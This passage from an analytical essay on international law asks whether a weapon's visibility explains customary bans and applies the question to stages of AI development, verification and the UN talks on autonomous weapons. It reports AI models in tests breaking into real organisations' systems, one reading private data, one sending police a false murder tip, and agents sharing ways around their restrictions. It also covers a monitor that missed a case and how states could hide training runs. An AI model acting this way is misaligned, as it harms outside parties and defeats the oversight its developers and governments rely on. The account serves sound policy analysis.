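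That same month, President Trump said he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said within days that these would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin told his military to prepare options for testing, and his spokesman said Russia would test if the United States did, to keep parity. A state that promises to test if its rival does is treating its restraint as a bargain rather than a legal obligation. China came closer to legal language. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, it urged the United States to renew its commitment to the moratorium and uphold a "global consensus on the ban on nuclear testing".

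It is also unclear why states have refrained from testing. Rusten notes that China, Russia and the United States have signed the 1996 treaty and so must not undermine its purpose, even though it is not in force. Their restraint may reflect that duty. India and Pakistan have not signed, so their restraint since 1998 is better evidence of custom.

Military interest also explains part of the pattern, because the states that gave up testing most readily had already learned most of what they could from it. The United States and Russia have data from decades of explosions and can maintain their weapons with computer simulations. Rusten thinks China would gain more than either of them if testing resumed.

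### Tests too small to identify

In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. It said China had used decoupling, a way of muffling the shock waves from an explosion. Rusten reports that an American official cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan. The CTBTO replied that its network had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart, far below the level at which it can identify a test, and that it could not determine their cause from the data. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published its ambassador's firm denial. Inspectors could settle the matter by visiting the site, but only once the test-ban treaty is in force.

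This dispute allows a better comparison than most because the 1996 treaty bans explosions of every size. Above about 500 tonnes, only North Korea has tested since 1998, and it announced its tests. Below that level, the United States has accused both Russia and China of testing, and Russia has raised questions about American experiments in Nevada. These suspicions mostly concern explosions too small for the monitoring network to confirm or rule out, as the visibility explanation predicts. But nobody has independently confirmed any of the alleged tests, so the pattern is evidence about whether states trust each other more than about whether they cheat.

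Better detection of small nuclear tests could provide a check on the visibility explanation. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve such detection. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that Washington was pressing for mutual visits. If the visibility explanation is right, and detection improves while the treaty and the value of small tests stay the same, there should be fewer disputes and a stronger claim that custom forbids all tests. If governments still speak only of a moratorium, poor detection was not the reason the ban had failed to become custom.

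### Destroying satellites

Anti-satellite missile tests are among the most visible military acts. The United States, China, India and Russia have each used a missile to destroy one of their own satellites. China's test in 2007 left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track from the ground. Russia's test in November 2021 left more than 1,500 and forced the crew of the International Space Station to shelter in their spacecraft. Other governments knew within hours or days who was responsible.

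Western governments mostly called the Russian test reckless and irresponsible rather than illegal. They had little specific law to cite, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but does not expressly ban firing a missile at one's own satellite.

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct any more of these tests, and more than 30 states have since made the same promise. That December the General Assembly called on every state to do so, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. Of the four states that have shown they can destroy a satellite this way, only the United States, which did so in 1985 and 2008, has given up testing. The many promises from states that have never had such a missile are weak evidence of custom.

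A political norm may be forming here, but it is too early to call it custom. Visibility let other states protest quickly, and the debris gave them a reason to object, but neither changed the views of the states that still want the option.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official copies. Around the time the treaty took effect in 1975, the Soviet Union was expanding a secret biological weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to do civilian research.

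Outsiders learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly through accidents and defectors. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States publicly questioned the outbreak in 1980, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. The British and American governments then protested in private, but President Yeltsin did not admit until 1992 that Russia had inherited an illegal programme.

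This roughly fits the visibility explanation. For years the largest known breach of a possession ban produced almost no public legal argument, and the little there was followed a leak that killed people on a particular date. Two governments had good evidence of the breach but kept it quiet for diplomatic reasons.

The breach did not destroy the ban, though. Moscow never claimed a right to hold biological weapons, so its conduct set no precedent for others. Nobody has since defended owning them, and in that respect the biological ban, which has no inspectors, is about as secure as the chemical ban, which has hundreds. This counts against the view that inspection turns a possession ban into custom.

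### What inspectors could and couldn't see

The strongest case for inspection is the supervised destruction of declared chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention set a deadline of 2007, with a possible extension to 2012, but Russia finished only in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Both kept paying for the work long after the final deadline, in view of the other parties, and that expense is good evidence of commitment.

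But when Crawford describes growing support for a customary ban on possession, he reports that supporters point to near-universal ratification, the long history of treaties against the weapons and governments' regular condemnation of their use, not to inspection. He does credit inspection with helping governments conclude the Convention, but concluding a treaty does not make its ban customary. Inspection may affect custom indirectly. Without inspectors, the United States might never have agreed to disarm, and a ban that left out a major owner would have had a much weaker claim to be general.

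Inspectors could also confirm only that declared weapons were gone, not that a state had declared everything. Syria, for example, joined the Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, all of which had left the country by mid-2014. By September 2018, Crawford notes, the OPCW had reported the destruction of 27 production facilities. But its inspectors never accepted that Syria's declaration was complete. In the decade after Syria made it, they raised 26 problems with it and resolved only seven.

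The Assad government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors search more widely. In 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the weapons programme. A team that went to Syria in May 2026 found undeclared munitions, related materials and many documents, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The munitions included rockets of the type used at Ghouta in 2013. The OPCW disclosed the find in its monthly report of 26 May, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026).

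By September, the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). On 24 November, OPCW director-general Sabrina Dallafior praised their cooperation, the state news agency reported (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

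The Ghouta rockets allow an unusually direct comparison of how long it takes to detect use and possession. UN investigators confirmed within four weeks that someone had fired sarin there. Inspectors didn't find the undeclared rockets of the same type for almost thirteen years, after the Syrian government had fallen.

Libya also hid chemical weapons. It declared its stockpile in 2004, but after Muammar Gaddafi's overthrow in 2011 the new government reported several hundred mustard-gas shells that he had kept back. Libya and Syria are the only declared owners whose governments fell to an armed revolt after they joined the Convention. Two dictatorships are a poor sample for judging the other six owners, but they are the only cases where someone has been able to search without the old government's control, and in both the declaration was false.

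Inspectors can therefore check whether a state has destroyed the weapons it admits to owning, but they are much less able to check for weapons it hides. If a customary ban on possession is forming, it is doing so without reliable proof that everyone complies. Even Assad's government, after joining the Convention, claimed to have no chemical weapons left rather than claiming a right to keep some, which supports the view that such a ban is forming.

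### Leaving the landmine treaty

A possession ban can lapse quickly when it depends on consent, as the ban on landmines does. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids parties to use, make or keep anti-personnel mines and requires them to destroy their stocks. A party can withdraw on six months' notice, unless it is at war when the notice runs out.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were withdrawing from the treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined it. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect that December, and those of Finland and Poland in early 2026. Ukraine could not complete a withdrawal because it was already at war. It announced instead that it was suspending the treaty, although the text has no provision for suspension.

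These five states may now buy and store mines again, and use them within the general laws of war, because neither the ban on possession nor the ban on use was customary law. The ICRC's 2005 study lists duties to take particular care with landmines and to remove them after a war, but no complete ban. By contrast, a state that leaves the Chemical Weapons Convention still may not use gas, because that ban is customary.

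The withdrawals also make the destruction of stockpiles weaker evidence of custom. Finland had destroyed more than a million mines by the end of 2015. The work was costly and public, but ten years later Finland gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. Destroying a stockpile shows that a state takes its treaty seriously, but a state can do so without believing that nobody may lawfully own the mines or accepting any duty beyond the treaty.

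Visibility doesn't explain the timing either. Mines were no harder to detect in 2025 than in 1997, but their military value to countries that border Russia had changed.

### Comparing the cases

The scores below are rough judgments. "Seen" means that outsiders would normally learn of the act or the weapon and know whose it was.

| Case | Seen? | Military value to states able to do it | Legal history | Result by December 2026 |
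|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using chemical weapons | Usually, though attackers often deny it | Low for most | Poison rules from 1874, treaty of 1925 | Customary ban |
| Possessing chemical weapons | Declared stocks yes, hidden ones no | Low for most | Treaty of 1993, with inspectors | Treaty ban; custom at best emerging |
| Possessing biological weapons | No | Low for most, high for the Soviet Union | Treaty of 1972, no inspectors | Treaty ban; custom at best emerging |
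| Possessing nuclear weapons | Yes, mostly | High | Limits since 1968; ban of 2017 without the owners | No customary ban |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Yes | Low once states could test underground | Treaty of 1963 | None since 1980; customary ban plausible |
| Underground tests above 500 tonnes | Yes | Lower for states with much test data | Treaty of 1996, not in force | Very rare; customary ban disputed |
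| Smaller nuclear tests | Often not | Uncertain | Treaty of 1996, not in force | Accusations and denials; customary ban disputed |
| Destroying satellites in tests | Yes | High for a few | Voluntary promises since 2022 | No customary ban |
| Possessing landmines | Only in part | Rising since 2022 near Russia | Treaty of 1997 | Treaty ban; five states have left |

Nuclear possession is enough to refute the claim that visibility alone produces a customary ban. Anti-satellite tests are further evidence against it. No weapon or act in the table that its owners value highly is banned by custom, however easy it is to see.

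It is harder to tell whether visibility is necessary for a customary ban. If it were, we would expect no settled customary bans on conduct that outsiders cannot see, and no row shows one. But the hidden cases are mostly possession bans, which are also recent and belong to disarmament law, so the structural explanation predicts the same result. Atmospheric testing helps separate the two explanations because it is visible peacetime conduct that states first restricted by treaty in 1963. If the law's structure were decisive, the ban should have stayed in treaties. There is a plausible case that it has become customary, which suggests that bans on visible conduct can do so when states no longer value that conduct.

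The comparison lacks its most useful case, a weapon that states own openly, that none of them wants and that no treaty forbids. If custom came to ban possession of such a weapon, secrecy would seem to be the main obstacle to customary bans on possessing other weapons. Such a case may not exist, because states seldom openly keep a weapon they have no use for.

The table's nine rows are also not fully independent cases, because the same few powers appear in most of them and negotiators dealt with chemical and biological weapons together for decades. The scores for military value are especially vulnerable to hindsight bias. The table can therefore rule out simple claims about visibility, but it cannot show how much visibility and military interest each matter.

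## Which stages of AI work can outsiders see?

Chemical weapons are usually easier to see when an army fires them than when a state stores them. AI follows this pattern only partly, if deployment corresponds to use and development to possession. Outsiders can notice the big buildings and large electricity supply needed to train a large AI system, but a drone that picks its own target can look exactly like one that a soldier steers.

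AI work also has more stages than making a shell and firing it. A developer trains a model, tests it, often uses it inside its own organisation (internal deployment) and may then release it to the public. Someone may later use it in a war or a crime.

### Training

A large training run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls it "a reasonably visible industrial event" because it needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished.

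How visible a developer's AI chips are depends on how the developer arranges them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 5,000 H100 chips, then a leading type, draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use. About 500 data centres worldwide already drew more than 10 megawatts, and over 80 per cent of data-centre power went to work other than AI. A 6-megawatt site therefore doesn't stand out, and a state that already had the chips could probably hide one.

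At the same rate, 100,000 chips in one place would need about 120 megawatts, and outsiders would probably notice the site. But a state could spread the same chips over 20 sites and network them together. Scher and Thiergart think a government set on breaking an agreement could easily afford to do this, even if it cost 30 per cent more.

Training a model to a given level of ability also gets easier to hide each year. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better methods cut the necessary computation about threefold a year, while chips improve to do about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year. If both rates held, the power needed would fall by a factor of 4.8 a year, so a run that took 120 megawatts would take 25 a year later and about 5 the year after that. Training for the most advanced models may stay visible for longer, because the largest data centres will probably keep needing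 a great deal of power.

Advanced AI chips are easier to track than secret data centres are to find, because fewer than 20 factories make the chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory. They want governments to start early, because chips that have already left the factory are harder to find.

Outsiders cannot tell from any of these traces what a developer is training, or why. According to Daley, one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Outsiders can often identify who owns a large site, but the owner may be renting the chips to someone else. A training run spread over several companies or countries is even harder to attribute.

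### What inspectors could check

An agreement could let outsiders see more of AI work. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to confirm both that developers had described their declared work truthfully and that nobody was using large numbers of chips for undeclared work. The paper proposes six largely independent ways of doing this.

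| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | A record of what each chip did | Unsolved security problems; states may have to replace older chips |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
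| Whistleblower programmes | Any kind of violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Any kind of violation | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Satellite images only supplement these methods. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner.

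Accounting for every chip is the hard part. Suppose, using invented figures, that a site has 5,000 chips, which gives it 3.6 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can confirm how it used 3.4 million of them. The remaining 200,000 may be too few for a banned training run. But 20 such sites would together have 4 million unexplained chip-hours, more than one whole site provides in a month, so inspectors would need to add up the unexplained hours across a whole country.

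Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might prove a run stayed below a given amount of computation without anyone knowing whether that limit made the model safe.

### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Monitoring that reassures one government can expose another's secrets. Inspectors of ordinary weapons also face this problem, but Daley argues that AI makes it worse. To check a training run, a monitor might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and how heavily a site uses its chips. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work. A rival might even work out the timing of a laboratory's experiments by combining summary reports with satellite images, job advertisements and published research.

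A government also has to consider what a rival could extract from the same data years later with better AI, so it may hand over less. The rival is then less certain that the government is complying and asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying. A better monitoring system can therefore make an agreement less likely.

Daley's remedy is to design the checks so that the inspected state can see exactly what a monitor collected, kept and passed on. Nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile government. But the feared spiral is also unproven, since no such agreement exists, and its strength would depend on how much a compliance report reveals. Joint trials could measure that before governments start negotiating.

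### Testing

Outsiders normally can't see a test that runs on a developer's own computers. In 2026, however, several tests affected other people's systems, and the dates give some idea of how long such harm can stay hidden.

Anthropic tests the hacking ability of its Claude models with exercises in simulated networks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that models in these exercises had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. The earliest case dated from April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July. It managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

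In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic reported another break-in by one of its models, this one from January. The model had read one person's private information, according to Muncaster (2026) in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test records, had missed the case. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. During those seven months, the affected party had no explanation from Anthropic.

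Development can therefore harm outsiders before a model goes on sale. Each break-in happened at a definite time, but the developer held the record that tied it to a model. If a developer with complete records can miss a case, outsiders are unlikely to be able to confirm that there were none. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe. It also found that a new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the worst of the four because it relied on the model's repeated description of its surroundings as a simulation.

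These cases came to light partly because a rival disclosed an incident. On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported that its models had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began its own search two days later. Published incidents are a poor guide to which developers have the most accidents, because a company that neither looks for accidents nor publishes them will appear to have none.

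Outside testers can see more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a trial in which the British government's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions that were outside the test's scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute published the results itself on 4 August. But this kind of scrutiny usually depends on the developer's consent. Muncaster cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic withheld a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the institute.

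Sometimes the evidence is public but nobody is looking for it. Muncaster also reports that independent researchers found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on an obscure German wiki, where the agents had been sharing answers to a research task and ways around their restrictions. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and the company confirmed it. The researchers were lucky on both counts, and otherwise might not have known whose agents wrote the posts. OpenAI said developers have no clear standard for reporting such incidents.

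Tracing an act to a company also doesn't show who decided on it. Nobody at Anthropic ordered an attack on a real organisation. In July the company thought the first three cases were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence selectively and acted recklessly. A foreign government that traced such a break-in to its source could not tell whether anyone in charge had wanted it. A similar problem arises when an enemy soldier kills a prisoner.

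### Internal deployment

A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Outsiders then learn about the model mainly from the developer, a whistleblower or an accident. For example, disclosures about the July 2026 incidents revealed that Anthropic had an unreleased research model about as capable as the strongest Anthropic model named in them.

This stage is the most like a secret stockpile, because some of the possible harm would stay inside the organisation, with no outside victim in a position to complain. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview considers whether a model with extensive access could tamper with a company's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. The published report omits some passages, which Anthropic's technical staff and some external reviewers can read. The reviewers can say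 whether the omissions are justified, but everyone else has to trust them.

Internal work can also affect outsiders directly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that models acted on real websites in unintended ways, including sites run by US federal, state and local agencies. The company judged the effects minimal and notified each agency. It did not name the organisations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but withholding the names makes it harder for outsiders to check the account.

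One case became public in more detail. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police had received the message in July, but a message sent through an ordinary web form gives little indication of whether it came from a person or an AI system.

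### Public release

Public release is the easiest stage to see. The developer usually announces the date and puts its name on the model, and anyone can try it. Outsiders can also be fairly sure when a company has not released a model to the public, though it may have shared one privately with a government or a few customers.

A model is harder to track after its release. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can monitor what customers do with it, but people who download a model can run copies that the developer never sees. Scher and Thiergart explain that a rule on how people use a model may require monitoring every copy, and small models already run on a laptop. Their most promising answer is to keep a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, in a few closely guarded data centres. This has to happen before release, because nobody can recall a file that thousands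 of people have downloaded.

### Attacks by autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) reports that about 40 countries have armed drones. Human operators normally choose the targets by video, but with different software the same aircraft could choose them itself. From the ground, an attack may look the same whether a human or the software chose the target.

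Laboratories can find gas in the soil after an attack, but a bomb crater contains no comparable sign of whether a person or a program chose the target. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) makes a similar contrast with nuclear arms control. Inspectors could distinguish two missiles that looked the same from outside by measuring neutrons from their warheads, but AI has no equivalent physical test that experts would all accept. Victims of an autonomous attack would therefore know that it had happened, and often who was responsible, but not whether it broke a rule against autonomy.

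Inspecting weapons in advance would help little. Armed forces would resist showing their software to foreigners, and they could install a different version after the inspectors left. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) suggested a less intrusive check in which inspectors would examine only the parts of a weapon that control firing, and its other software would stay secret. If an order to fire could come from the secret software, inspectors would assume that AI could give it. Mittelsteadt also proposed technical measures to detect later changes to the software, as a starting point for engineers, not finished tools.

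Outsiders might look for indirect signs of autonomy. Altmann mentions reactions too fast for a human and swarms that would need an implausible number of operators. These signs can mislead investigators. If 20 of 100 drone attacks are autonomous, and a suspiciously fast reaction occurs in half of the autonomous attacks and a tenth of the others, investigators would flag 10 autonomous attacks and 8 human-controlled ones. An accused government could then deny any one of the 18 with some plausibility. These numbers are also invented, but the share of false alarms rises as autonomous attacks become rarer.

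Altmann's own proposal is to check after the attack. It would work in four steps.

1. The control station would record what the operator saw and did, and who the operator and commander were. The weapon would separately record when it fired.
2. Each recording would get a short code, calculated from its contents. Changing even one bit of the recording would change the code, but nobody could reconstruct the recording from the code.
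3. An international body would collect the codes soon after the attack, while the state kept the recordings.
4. Months later, when the recordings no longer had military value, the body could ask for some of them and check that they still matched their codes.

The scheme would make it hard to invent evidence of human control afterwards, and it would reveal few military secrets during the fighting. But it depends on states agreeing to keep the records, and a state might leave out an attack. The body would then need witnesses or other evidence to discover the omission. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study ways of cheating. The scheme would also make the attacker responsible for keeping the evidence, whereas investigators of a gas attack can often collect it from the victims.

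Outsiders can find it hard to confirm that autonomous weapons have been used. In 2024, Altmann could say only that early ones "may have been used" in Libya in 2020 and Ukraine in 2023.

### Cyberattacks and fabricated media

The victim of a cyberattack may notice missing data or a broken system without learning who caused it or whether AI helped. The company that supplied the AI may know more. Rankiteo's *Anthropic Breach Incident Score* summarises an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude to do most of the work. Anthropic uncovered the campaign and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A developer can do this only when attackers use accounts on its own service. If they had run a downloaded model on their own machines, no supplier would have had the records.

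The break-ins during tests make attribution even harder. An intrusion that looks like state espionage might come from a company's poorly isolated test, and the company may not know this for some time.

Fabricated images, recordings and videos work only if people see them, so the fakes themselves are public, but copying can remove most signs of where they came from. Some viewers will never learn that they are false. Accused governments can also dismiss real evidence as fabricated. Russia's envoy gave this kind of reply to Ukraine's report on tear gas. AI makes convincing fakes cheaper to produce, so such denials become more plausible, whether or not they are true.

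### Comparing the stages

The table rates each stage on the three properties that "visible" can mean. The ratings are judgments and apply when no special inspection agreement is in force.

| Stage | Is there a visible event? | Can outsiders tell who is responsible? | Can they confirm its absence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training at one very large site | Partly; construction is visible, the start of a run usually isn't | Usually the owner, less often the customer | Fairly well |
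| Training spread over small sites | Rarely | With difficulty | Poorly |
| Testing | Only if it affects someone outside | Often only if the developer says so | Poorly |
| Internal deployment | Only after a leak, disclosure or outside harm | Often only if the developer says so | Poorly |
| Public release | Yes | Usually | Well |
| Autonomous attack in war | The attack, but not the autonomy | Often the attacker, but not whether a human chose the target | Poorly |
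| AI-assisted cyberattack | Sometimes, and perhaps much later | Often disputed | Poorly |
| Fabricated media | Yes, once it spreads, though people may not know it is fake | Often not | Poorly |

Development is not always harder to see than deployment. A very large training site is easier to spot than a model being used inside a company, and outsiders can tell what the site is for at least as easily as they can tell whether a drone is autonomous. Inspection could change several of these ratings, but inspectors would need access to chips and data centres to check training, the developer's own records to check testing and internal deployment, and the army's records to check autonomous attacks.

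## What the explanations predict for bans on AI

Inspectors can see most AI work only if someone lets them in, and customary law gives no one a right to enter. The visibility explanation therefore predicts that customary law will first forbid harmful uses of AI that outsiders can see without inspections. The use would have to be a distinct event that other governments could trace to a state, and it would have to hurt people whose government would protest. For example, an AI-run cyberattack that shut down a neighbouring country's hospitals would qualify if several governments traced it to the same army. Bans on training or keeping an AI system would need a treaty and inspectors.

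The visibility explanation also suggests that custom growing out of protests would probably forbid effects, such as killing civilians, without restricting how autonomous a weapon can be, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a person or a program chose a drone's target.

The military-interest explanation predicts that states will accept a customary ban only on AI uses they can do without. That would make autonomous drones a poor candidate for such a ban, even if every autonomous attack became easy to prove.

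The explanation from the structure of the law predicts that rules on conduct in war will become custom, while other rules on AI will need treaties or national law. Some of the customary rules may not need new state practice, because the conclusions of the UN's International Law Commission allow some cautious deduction when a possible rule falls under a more general one. Custom already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a lawyer could infer that it forbids an autonomous weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. No similar general rule covers the size of a training run.

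The table applies these predictions to five possible bans on what states do.

| Possible ban | Visibility | Military interest | Structure of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run cyberattacks on hospitals | Custom, if victims notice and can trace them | Custom, if states can do without such attacks | Custom in war, less clear in peacetime |
| Letting software choose human targets in war | Little custom, since autonomy is hard to see | No custom while armies value it | Custom, at least where general rules of war already apply |
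| Letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons | Little custom, since outsiders can't check | Custom, since few governments seem to want this | Custom, as conduct in war |
| Faking another country's election news | Little custom, since the source is often disputed | No custom while states value it | Treaty or national law |
| Training a system above a set size | Treaty with inspectors | No ban while powerful states want the system | Treaty or national law |

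The nuclear case best distinguishes between the explanations. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in a political statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If the nuclear powers came to treat this as a legal duty without being able to check one another's compliance, visibility would look less important than defenders of that explanation suppose.

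### When the actor is a company

Private companies train most of the leading AI models, which makes all three predictions harder to apply. Under the Commission's conclusion 4, custom comes primarily from the practice of states, though the practice of international organisations also contributes in certain cases. The conduct of other actors, including companies, does not contribute, but it may be relevant when lawyers assess what states do.

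If every leading developer stopped training models above a certain size for ten years, that would not be state practice. It would help to create custom only through what governments did about it, for example if they ordered the pause and said that international law required it. Similarly, a company that built a dangerous system would set no precedent for states. When models belonging to Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, the break-ins themselves were not state practice for or against a customary ban, though a government's decision to prosecute the developer, or to protest to the country where it is based, could be.

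A customary rule on AI development would therefore probably require states to control their companies. Custom already includes a general duty of this kind. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. But a government that does not know what a laboratory is doing with an unreleased model is not knowingly allowing it.

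Laws and licences would be the main evidence that states accept such a duty. The Commission warns that how a state interprets and applies a law sometimes matters more than its text, so a ban that no regulator enforces would be weak evidence. The absence of a law is even weaker evidence, because a government may not have considered the question.

### The EU's ban on certain uses

Article 5 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024), which has applied since February 2025, forbids companies and public bodies to market, put into service or use certain AI systems, including those that manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm, score people on their social behaviour and penalise them unfairly for it, or infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. One of the bans covers only use. It forbids police to use AI to identify people in public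 places in real time by their faces or other bodily features, with some exceptions.

Article 5 does not ban building these systems. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. But the Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for one's own use, so a developer could break Article 5 with a finished system it never sold or released.

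This looks a good deal like the Geneva Protocol, which banned using gas but not stockpiling it. It fits the visibility explanation, because the Act applies mainly once a product leaves the laboratory. It fits the other two explanations about as well. European governments want an AI industry, so they had good reason to protect research, and the structural explanation predicts that peacetime rules will appear in ordinary legislation.

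The EU's ban on using AI to infer emotions at work shows why national or EU law depends less on visibility than customary law does. An employee may never learn that her employer is using such software. The EU could ban the practice anyway because it gave regulators the power to demand documents and impose fines, which no regulator can do under customary law.

The EU's AI Act could count as practice by the EU or its member states, but it is weak evidence of custom. European lawmakers were choosing rules for their own market, which does not show that they thought international law required those rules. The Act also excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it covers little of the conduct on which a customary ban on AI weapons would have to be based.

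### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed a ban on AI weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting possible elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The drafts distinguished use from possession much as the older law on gas did.

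As of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contained three prohibitions on use, covering weapons that are indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use, weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, and attacks on civilians. Under a fourth paragraph, on possession, states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. They could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards.

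The day before the group finished, its chair removed what was then paragraph 34, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). This was almost certainly the paragraph on possession, because Austria regretted losing a text on "manufacturing and other issues", and the numbering of the two drafts matches. The chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which implies a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. He added that the subject could return in future negotiations on an instrument.

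The chair's explanation supports the structural account, since a duty about making and storing weapons had to wait for a treaty while prohibitions tied to the laws of war could stay. He did not mention verification in his reasons. Military interest may have motivated the objection to "shall", but states would have given up little by accepting the paragraph, which covered only weapons they could never lawfully use.

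The definition the experts adopted would also be hard to apply in customary law. Aurel Sari's EJIL: Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines the phrase "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". In a military network, one sensor may find a target, another system may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to list the autonomous weapons in advance. This is a bigger problem for a possession ban than for a use ban. After an attack, investigators with access to the records could work out which components had taken part, but an inspector at a depot might not be able to tell what to count as an autonomous weapon.

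The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after several governments had tried to limit what it meant. In the same transcript, Portugal's delegate said that the group was neither codifying nor developing international law, and France's pointed out that the text was not a treaty. Such statements make the report poor evidence that states accept any new ban as law. The United Nations General Assembly has also reaffirmed, in resolution 80/57, that autonomous weapons must not be used if they can't comply with the laws of war. That is close to a truism, and it doesn't settle which weapons can't comply.

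### The review conference of November 2026

The parties to the Convention then had to decide what to do with the report. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia said it saw no convincing case for additional prohibitions and pointed to the "big advantages" of autonomous weapons, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia thought each state should decide for itself how humans control such weapons. Austria wanted the conference to open negotiations on a new protocol.

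*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries favoured binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker over the last two days. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol became one for a "framework protocol", and then for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30 a.m. on 21 November. Løvold's account comes from an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) also reports that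 states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules.

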